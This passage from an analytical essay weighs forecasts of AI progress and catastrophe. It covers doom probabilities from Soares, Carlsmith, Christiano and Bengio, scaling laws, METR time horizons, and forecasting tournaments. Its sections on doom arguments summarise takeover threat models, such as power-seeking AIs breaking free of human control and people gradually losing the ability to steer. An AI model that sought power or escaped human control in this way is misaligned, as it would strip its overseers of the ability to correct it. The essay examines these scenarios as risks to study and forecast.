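Soares's better point is that a writer chooses which outcome, doom or survival, has to meet all the conditions. For example, he supposed that survival required at least 20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment and a competent, safety-minded research culture. Giving these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% puts survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. Anyone making a staged argument, for doom or for survival, therefore has to show that each condition is necessary.

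A low probability of doom can be overconfident too. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster. Carlsmith was unsure of his estimate. It ranged from about 1% to 40% as he varied his inputs from optimistic to pessimistic, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

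In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Much of such a rise could come from his first two premises, which look more likely now than in 2021. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite expected dates between 2027 and 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. Setting both premises at 95% and leaving the other four unchanged gives about 9%.

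### What reviewers of the book said

Critical reviews of the 2025 book mostly attack the links between the steps of its argument. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes "a completely abstract argument" where its author had hoped for a detailed account of how current systems work and why safety methods will fail. Some of that detail is on the book's website, where *Resources for Chapter 2* covers how modern AIs work and why they differ from ordinary software. But the book itself still reasons from general features of minds to a confident forecast, as one would expect of a hedgehog.

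*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a more specific objection to step 7. It argues that AIs about as capable as humans could do more alignment research in months than the field has done so far, and that each generation could build a slightly stronger successor it can trust. Soares had already rejected a related idea in his comments on Carlsmith. He expected that combining weak, obedient systems would either fail to produce a strong one or produce one that was no longer obedient. Neither side has demonstrated its claim at the relevant level of capability, and the answer depends on how gradually AI improves.

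The same issue came up in the comments on *The Problem*, MIRI's statement, on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought that three years of working with near-human AIs would make a takeover look about three times less likely. The reply was that nobody can forecast such a period with much confidence, which is why MIRI talks about "default outcomes". That is a reasonable way to describe what happens if nobody intervenes, but it is less help to a reader who wants to know how likely intervention is.

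Soares thinks few AIs will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so serious warnings will be rare. He also thinks governments would fail to learn from them, as he believes they failed to learn from Covid-19. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that drew a strong reaction. If Soares is right, there will be little evidence for the framework until it is too late. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. 80,000 Hours lists it with several other critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

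People can accept Yudkowsky and Soares's framework without sharing their confidence. The sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong endorses their thesis with one change, adding "probably" before "dies". Its author agrees with them about how the world works but is less sure of it.

### Worried writers who combine several considerations

Carlsmith's concern is substantial, but he reasons differently from Soares. He told Soares that he gives more weight to hopeful possibilities on many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves and how well society responds. He also allows that thinking about AIs as rational agents may be confused altogether. In the report he adds two outside-view doubts, that forecasts this specific are usually wrong and that most people he talks to about the subject are already worried. But his six premises concern one kind of danger, AIs that seek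 power, so he is fox-like mainly in his doubts and his willingness to revise.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AIs on human feedback, described two kinds of failure in a 2019 essay. In the slow one, AIs pursue measurable targets so effectively that people gradually lose the ability to steer. In the sudden one, power-seeking systems break free of human control. In April 2023 he estimated a 22% chance that AIs take over and a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, with almost half of that 20% coming from causes other than a takeover. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way during the same period.

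Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, worries about loss of control, malicious use and the concentration of power. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. Christiano's and Bengio's estimates predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and Carlsmith's "more than 10%" is older still, so these figures may not reflect their current views. The three estimates also cover different outcomes and time periods.

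Some arguments for concern need no assumption about what AIs want. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the raw power superintelligence would give people, and that it would make dangerous technologies much easier to develop. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Growiec and Prettner add an economic route, in which firms hand decisions to AIs to keep up with faster, cheaper competitors that do so, until people control little that matters.

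These routes are partly independent of the one in the 2025 book, since malicious users could do great harm with an obedient AI. But all of them become more likely if AI is very powerful. Someone who gave each route a modest probability could reach a high total without being sure of any single framework, though the total would be lower than if the routes were fully independent.

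## Do confident predictions that scaling will succeed, or fail, rest on a single framework?

Confident predictions about scaling mostly do rest on a single framework. Every argument about catastrophe depends on how powerful AI becomes, and the most confident forecasts of that come from two rival ideas. One is that ability rises steadily with computing power. The other is that today's systems lack something that more data cannot supply. By December 2026, the first idea had predicted progress much better than the second on tasks that a computer can check, but it had done less well on open-ended work.

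The same questions apply to commentators who predict that scaling will succeed and to those who predict it will fail. Does one idea generate their predictions? Did they say in advance what would count against that idea? Did they revise their views after a prediction failed? Whether their predictions came true doesn't determine whether they are foxes or hedgehogs.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more computing power and data, applied to similar methods, will keep producing more general ability. It draws on measurements that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, fell smoothly as the model's size, the amount of training text or the computation used in training grew. Loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation, so ten times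 the computation cut the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times cut it by about 29%.

Kaplan's team had advised putting most extra computation into bigger models, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.4 trillion words and word fragments. It beat a model four times its size that was trained on about a fifth as much text.

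Scaling laws describe how loss falls with more computation but do not explain why, so they are not a causal model. The scaling hypothesis adds the claim that lower loss will keep bringing broader ability. It would therefore be in doubt if loss stopped falling despite more computation, or if loss kept falling while abilities stalled.

Reports circulated from late 2024 that loss had begun to stall, but the latest figures show it falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's code. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Better methods can lower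 loss too, so the figures don't show that bigger training runs alone caused the acceleration.

The phrase "similar methods" is a weak point. Since 2024, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and have let models reason at length and run programs. Counting all of this as scaling makes the hypothesis very hard to refute.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

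FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. According to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), weeks later an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward.

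The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

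The speed of that growth is better established than the exact lengths. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimated the figures from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes some of the early growth less impressive, but horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

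Results on open-ended work are much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

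Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizon for September was 26.7 hours at 80% success. The central estimates from the companies' own work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times. Naam's data barely cover Anthropic, and some real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but even a tenth of the gap would matter to someone planning to hand over a job to AI.

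### Two forecasters who trusted the trend

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by counting powers of ten. He estimated that computation was growing by about half a power of ten a year and that better algorithms added about the same, which together make a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes such as letting a chatbot reason for longer or use a computer. He concluded that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

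Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made forecasts with dates attached since at least 2023. Several forecasts from each man have reached their dates or are close to them.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, will fall within a model generation or two | Correct. OpenAI's o1 beat the human experts' score that September |
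| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: AI will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Correct for mathematics and much coding, but not for the office work that Hong tested |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Not yet due, and more plausible than when he wrote |
| Amodei, August 2023: in two or three years, an AI could seem like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation | Correct |
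| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve | Wrong on timing. Alphabet put its own share at nearly half that October |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI that beats Nobel prizewinners in most relevant fields will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due. Mathematics fits the description, but most other fields don't |

Aschenbrenner looks like a hedgehog because nearly all his forecasts about capability come from one calculation, which he extended to national security and the world economy. He did acknowledge that companies might run out of training data. He also thought human-level AI would probably arrive by about 2030 or take much longer, because spending cannot keep multiplying forever. Slow progress in the 2030s would therefore count against his forecast.

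Amodei hedged more than his reputation suggests. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and in January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. His earliest date therefore slipped by about a year, while his framework stayed the same. He also sells AI, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic about its progress.

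Their record fits Tetlock's results better than it first seems. In his study, rules that projected recent trends forward beat both foxes and hedgehogs, and a person whose one big idea is to extend a trend gets some of that advantage. But two famous names are a biased sample, because many people extrapolate trends, as Ray Kurzweil did with computing decades earlier, and readers remember the ones whose trends continued.

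### Marcus, LeCun and the missing ingredient

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but badly on others. A child who learns a rule can apply it to any new case, whereas a network may learn only a pattern that fits its examples. On this view, a system without explicit rules and a stable model of the world will keep making strange mistakes however large it grows. Marcus recommends hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules and facts.

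Yann LeCun argues that a language model's mistakes accumulate because it writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance e of containing an unrecoverable mistake, the chance that n pieces are all sound is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces has about a 37% chance of being sound, and one of 10,000 pieces about 0.005%. LeCun adds that text carries too little information about the physical world, since a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data by eye as the largest language models have from text. He wants systems to learn a "world model" that predicts the results of actions, and to plan with it.

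The formula holds only if mistakes are independent and can't be corrected. A model that runs its code, sees an error and fixes it breaks both assumptions. A task that takes a skilled person 27 hours also requires far more than 10,000 pieces of text. So the argument doesn't establish a general limit. It may still explain why models do worse when they get no feedback on their mistakes, and METR found them weakest in roughly those conditions.

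LeCun's clearest miss dates from January 2022, when he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were answering that question correctly within about a year. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system, a forecast that can't be judged until 2030. He has since left Meta to start a company that builds world models. He is less confident about dates than about methods. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and noted that this hardly differed from what OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying.

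Marcus has a mixed record too. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. His forecasts for single years did better. In March 2024 he correctly predicted that by the end of the year there would be several models at GPT-4's level, no huge leap beyond it and no reliable cure for invented facts. He was also right that human-level AI would not arrive in 2025. But these were mostly predictions that little would change in a few months, which are usually safe, so their success is little evidence of whether deep learning is hitting a wall.

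Marcus has gone further than most commentators in stating what would prove him wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on a list of tasks that AI would not master by the end of 2029, including working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk did not accept. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, later accepted a bet on ten tasks, to be settled at the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Marcus comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above 9%, while Brundage needs a 91% chance. The bet therefore suggests that Brundage is confident but shows little about how confident Marcus is. Some of the tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, are also extremely hard.

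Whether Marcus has revised his view depends on what counts as a hybrid. When models began using code and search tools to solve problems, he said this vindicated the hybrid systems he had recommended for decades. Supporters of scaling credit the same models' success to scale. Both claims have some merit, because the models combine enormous networks with ordinary programs, but we can only tell which is right by testing a prediction on which they differ. Marcus could say how well a network would do without tools, and his opponents could say which result would show that the success came mainly from the tools.

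### AI as a normal technology

A third framework concerns how quickly society changes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and contrast their view with visions of AI as something like a separate species.

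Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the view on a chart whose axes are how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle are high on the first and low on the second. People who want technology to fit existing institutions are low on the first and high on the second. The three researchers place themselves high on both. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and human and organisational change to determine how fast the effects arrive.

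Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly may ignore clinical trials, which take years. Someone else may point to the trials without going on to ask, as Kapoor and colleagues want to, how testing could become faster.

This framework's predictions about speed come from one idea, that people and organisations adapt slowly. A heading in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns readers drawn to the thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood it. That is consistent, since a thesis about adoption is neither strengthened by a weak model nor weakened by a strong one that saturates FrontierMath. The same guide explains why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published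 in 2025. A fox would be more inclined to give each view some weight.

The hard part is working out what would count against it. The four theses that Kapoor and colleagues list contain no dates or quantities, and slow adoption so far is weak support because most rival views also expect some delay. Three observations would be more telling:

- **Open-ended research.** Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. They plan to repeat the test with better models, and a run of accepted papers would count against the chasm.
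- **Fast change in slow institutions.** If new medicines began reaching patients in a year or two while the approval process stayed as it is, the supposed bottleneck would not be one.
- **Replacement of organisations.** Slow adaptation matters less if new firms run largely by AI take customers from firms that have not adapted. Rapid growth of such firms across many industries would be a serious problem for the thesis.

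They have turned only the first of these into a regular test. They published their claim about the chasm ten days before METR reported its weak results on open-ended tasks, so the claim counts as a modest success. Since 2025 they have made recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, a leading topic of their research, and they say they take it seriously. Their central claim about bottlenecks has not changed.

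### Patel's reversal

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent about a year and a half arguing that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness at work. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AIs would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

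AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, barely managed school competition problems in 2024 and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because a lab can try many combinations of known ideas and measure whether each one improves a model. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that proving theorems is different from asking powerful questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask such questions, and that AI research needs new theory even less than mathematics does.

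He also relies on evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an outside assessor, found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the finding.

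Patel's change of mind counts in his favour, because he said what he used to think, gave the evidence that moved him and replied to critics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still argues that missing learning abilities limit models at ordinary jobs. But his new forecast depends heavily on one analogy, between mathematics and AI research, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI designed for them. A person can replace one framework with another and be just as confident in it. Patel gave no probabilities before or after, so nobody can measure his revision against Bayes' theorem as Tetlock did with his experts.

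Other people changed their minds in smaller steps. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. A doubling of speed is evidence that scarce computing power does not yet stop extra research labour from helping, but a shortage could still do so later.

Quick revision can go wrong too. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that progress had fallen short of a fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which models would have reached an eight-hour horizon by then. The horizon's doubling time was about 135 days that year, and by METR's latest figure it is about 110. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th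 of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. METR's 27 hours is closer to the first forecast, but it comes from new, harder tasks, so it is not a fair test of which guess was better.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw much of the same evidence as Patel but was more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself so efficiently that years of progress would take months, with computing power roughly fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who debated him, put the chance of such rapid self-improvement above 50%.

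Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly over one causal model, the feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research. Kokotajlo trusts it enough to build his forecast on it. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence but still gives it real weight, which is closer to how a fox would treat it. One conversation isn't enough to tell how many other frameworks Erdil uses.

Erdil expects 2027 to bring AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. To see how much the outcome should change a reader's view, suppose that the reader trusts both models equally, and that Kokotajlo gives full automation a 55% chance and Erdil gives it 7%, which is an assumed figure. If full automation doesn't happen, the reader's trust in Kokotajlo's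 model should fall from 50% to about 33%. If it does happen, that trust should rise to about 89%.

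## Have generalist forecasters been more accurate than AI specialists on AI questions?

No. In the largest tournament to compare the two groups, both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the generalists' forecasts were further off. But that finding is based on only four closely related outcomes, and the groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Since 2025, the two groups have made similar forecasts about AI, and these have often been too low.

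The commentators in the last two sections chose which predictions to make and when. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions by the same deadline, which makes their records much easier to compare.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that some people claimed to have foreseen the Covid-19 pandemic, but he and Tetlock could find no systematic record of what large numbers of people expected from such dangers. The organisers wanted to create such a record for AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

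The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in one of its subjects. Hadshar's summary, co-written with the institute, swaps these two figures, but it also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80. Only about 30 of the experts answered those questions as AI specialists.

Participants went through four stages. First, each person made forecasts alone. Next, they joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged the two kinds of team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

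The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once the answers were known. A prize for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone, so for later dates they rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also paid for persuasive explanations. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions, while the institute counts 172, probably because many questions asked about several dates.

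The experts were an unusual sample and may differ from AI researchers in general. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers are more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues. The "AI experts" in the results below are therefore people who knew the subject and chose to stay in the tournament.

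### What each group got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. For four outcomes concerning what AI systems could do, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the result AI reached.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
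|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly, though the experts were less wrong on all four questions. If these are treated as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

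The four results are not separate reasons to trust the experts, because all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. Anyone who expected quick improvement would have done well on the whole set. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four.

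On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

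In both fields, the specialists expected more technical progress than the generalists did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the generalists' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The AI specialists may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. But people who work on a technology may simply tend to expect a lot of it, which would have produced the same pattern without any special insight.

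Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a small gap that could easily have been due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

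Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock reported the same result in 2005. The institute attributes its forecasters' failure partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individual forecasts, though there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

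The tournament's longer-range questions have not been resolved yet. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Asked when an AI would have a long list of advanced capabilities, experts said 2046 and superforecasters 2060. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy so far and how worried they were about the long run.

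### Steinhardt's earlier forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, includes a smaller, earlier test that produced a similar underestimate. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned paid forecasters from the company Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would achieve on several benchmarks each June until 2025. They expected a score of about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. The best model reached about 50%, roughly what they had expected for 2025.

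Steinhardt and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following year, and in 2023 he compared them with those of the other groups on MATH and MMLU. He and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best, followed by the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, who had again underestimated progress, and finally Hypermind's forecasters.

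Two of the tournament's four AI outcomes are scores on these same benchmarks, so Steinhardt's ranking partly repeats the evidence above. It adds Metaculus, whose users are mostly not AI specialists and whose forecasts beat the experts'. Those users were self-selected and could keep updating their forecasts, so their good result may owe as much to those conditions as to who was forecasting. Steinhardt himself missed, admitted it, changed his forecast and did well the next time. An AI specialist can therefore learn from a miss, as Tetlock found foxes did, although one person's success on two benchmarks proves little.

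### How people immersed in AI did on 2025

The next test used one-year forecasts from people who follow AI closely. The AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly its own readers and followers, and Epoch AI analysed the results. About 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

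| Question | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
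| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on two of the other benchmarks. The low starting figures make them look a little more impressive than they were, because OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% soon after the survey opened, so some later respondents were forecasting a smaller jump. Even so, these forecasts look much better than those from 2022. The horizon was shorter, and by then there was a visible trend to extend.

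The forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, the largest miss on any benchmark. A few dozen people explained their answers, and Epoch thinks two mistakes stand out. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extending its existing trend. Others reasoned that companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest a dangerous ability to hack. The second argument is a plausible inside view, based on how companies behave, but it led people to a worse forecast.

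Extending a trend also failed at times. Many respondents who forecast revenue assumed that it would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Although the starting figure they saw was out of date, even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Patel had written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as the possible exception.

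The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger its models posed in several areas. The median respondent put the chance of a rise at 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many people had doubted that a chatbot could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time.

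People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Epoch gives one reason why a person's timeline need not predict their score. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil might agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about how much can be learned from them. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

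The survey had no separate group of superforecasters, so it doesn't compare generalists with specialists. It shows that people who know AI well, including many who expect catastrophe, can make good one-year forecasts of benchmark scores and still misjudge what happens outside the benchmarks.

### The panel that compares the groups now

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. Every month it collects new forecasts from about 340 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because all of them answer the same questions, the panel is the best continuing test of generalists against specialists.

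In its first three rounds, the groups mostly agreed. Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' on 69% of the questions about AI progress. They expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. The experts' specialisms also made surprisingly little difference, which gives little support to the idea that economists doubt AI and engineers believe in it. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in 408 pairings and found a significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

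Agreement did not make the forecasts accurate. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best four earlier models had each solved one. Some other model had already solved three of those five problems, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

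By spring 2026 both groups had raised their expectations. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On that scale a 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and a 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares those answers with new ones that 264 of the same respondents gave in April and May 2026.

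| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. They had started lower, and a year of rapid progress gave them more reason to revise. One would hope for this sort of revision from a fox, but nobody will know until 2040 whether it was the right size. These shifts are also averages, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

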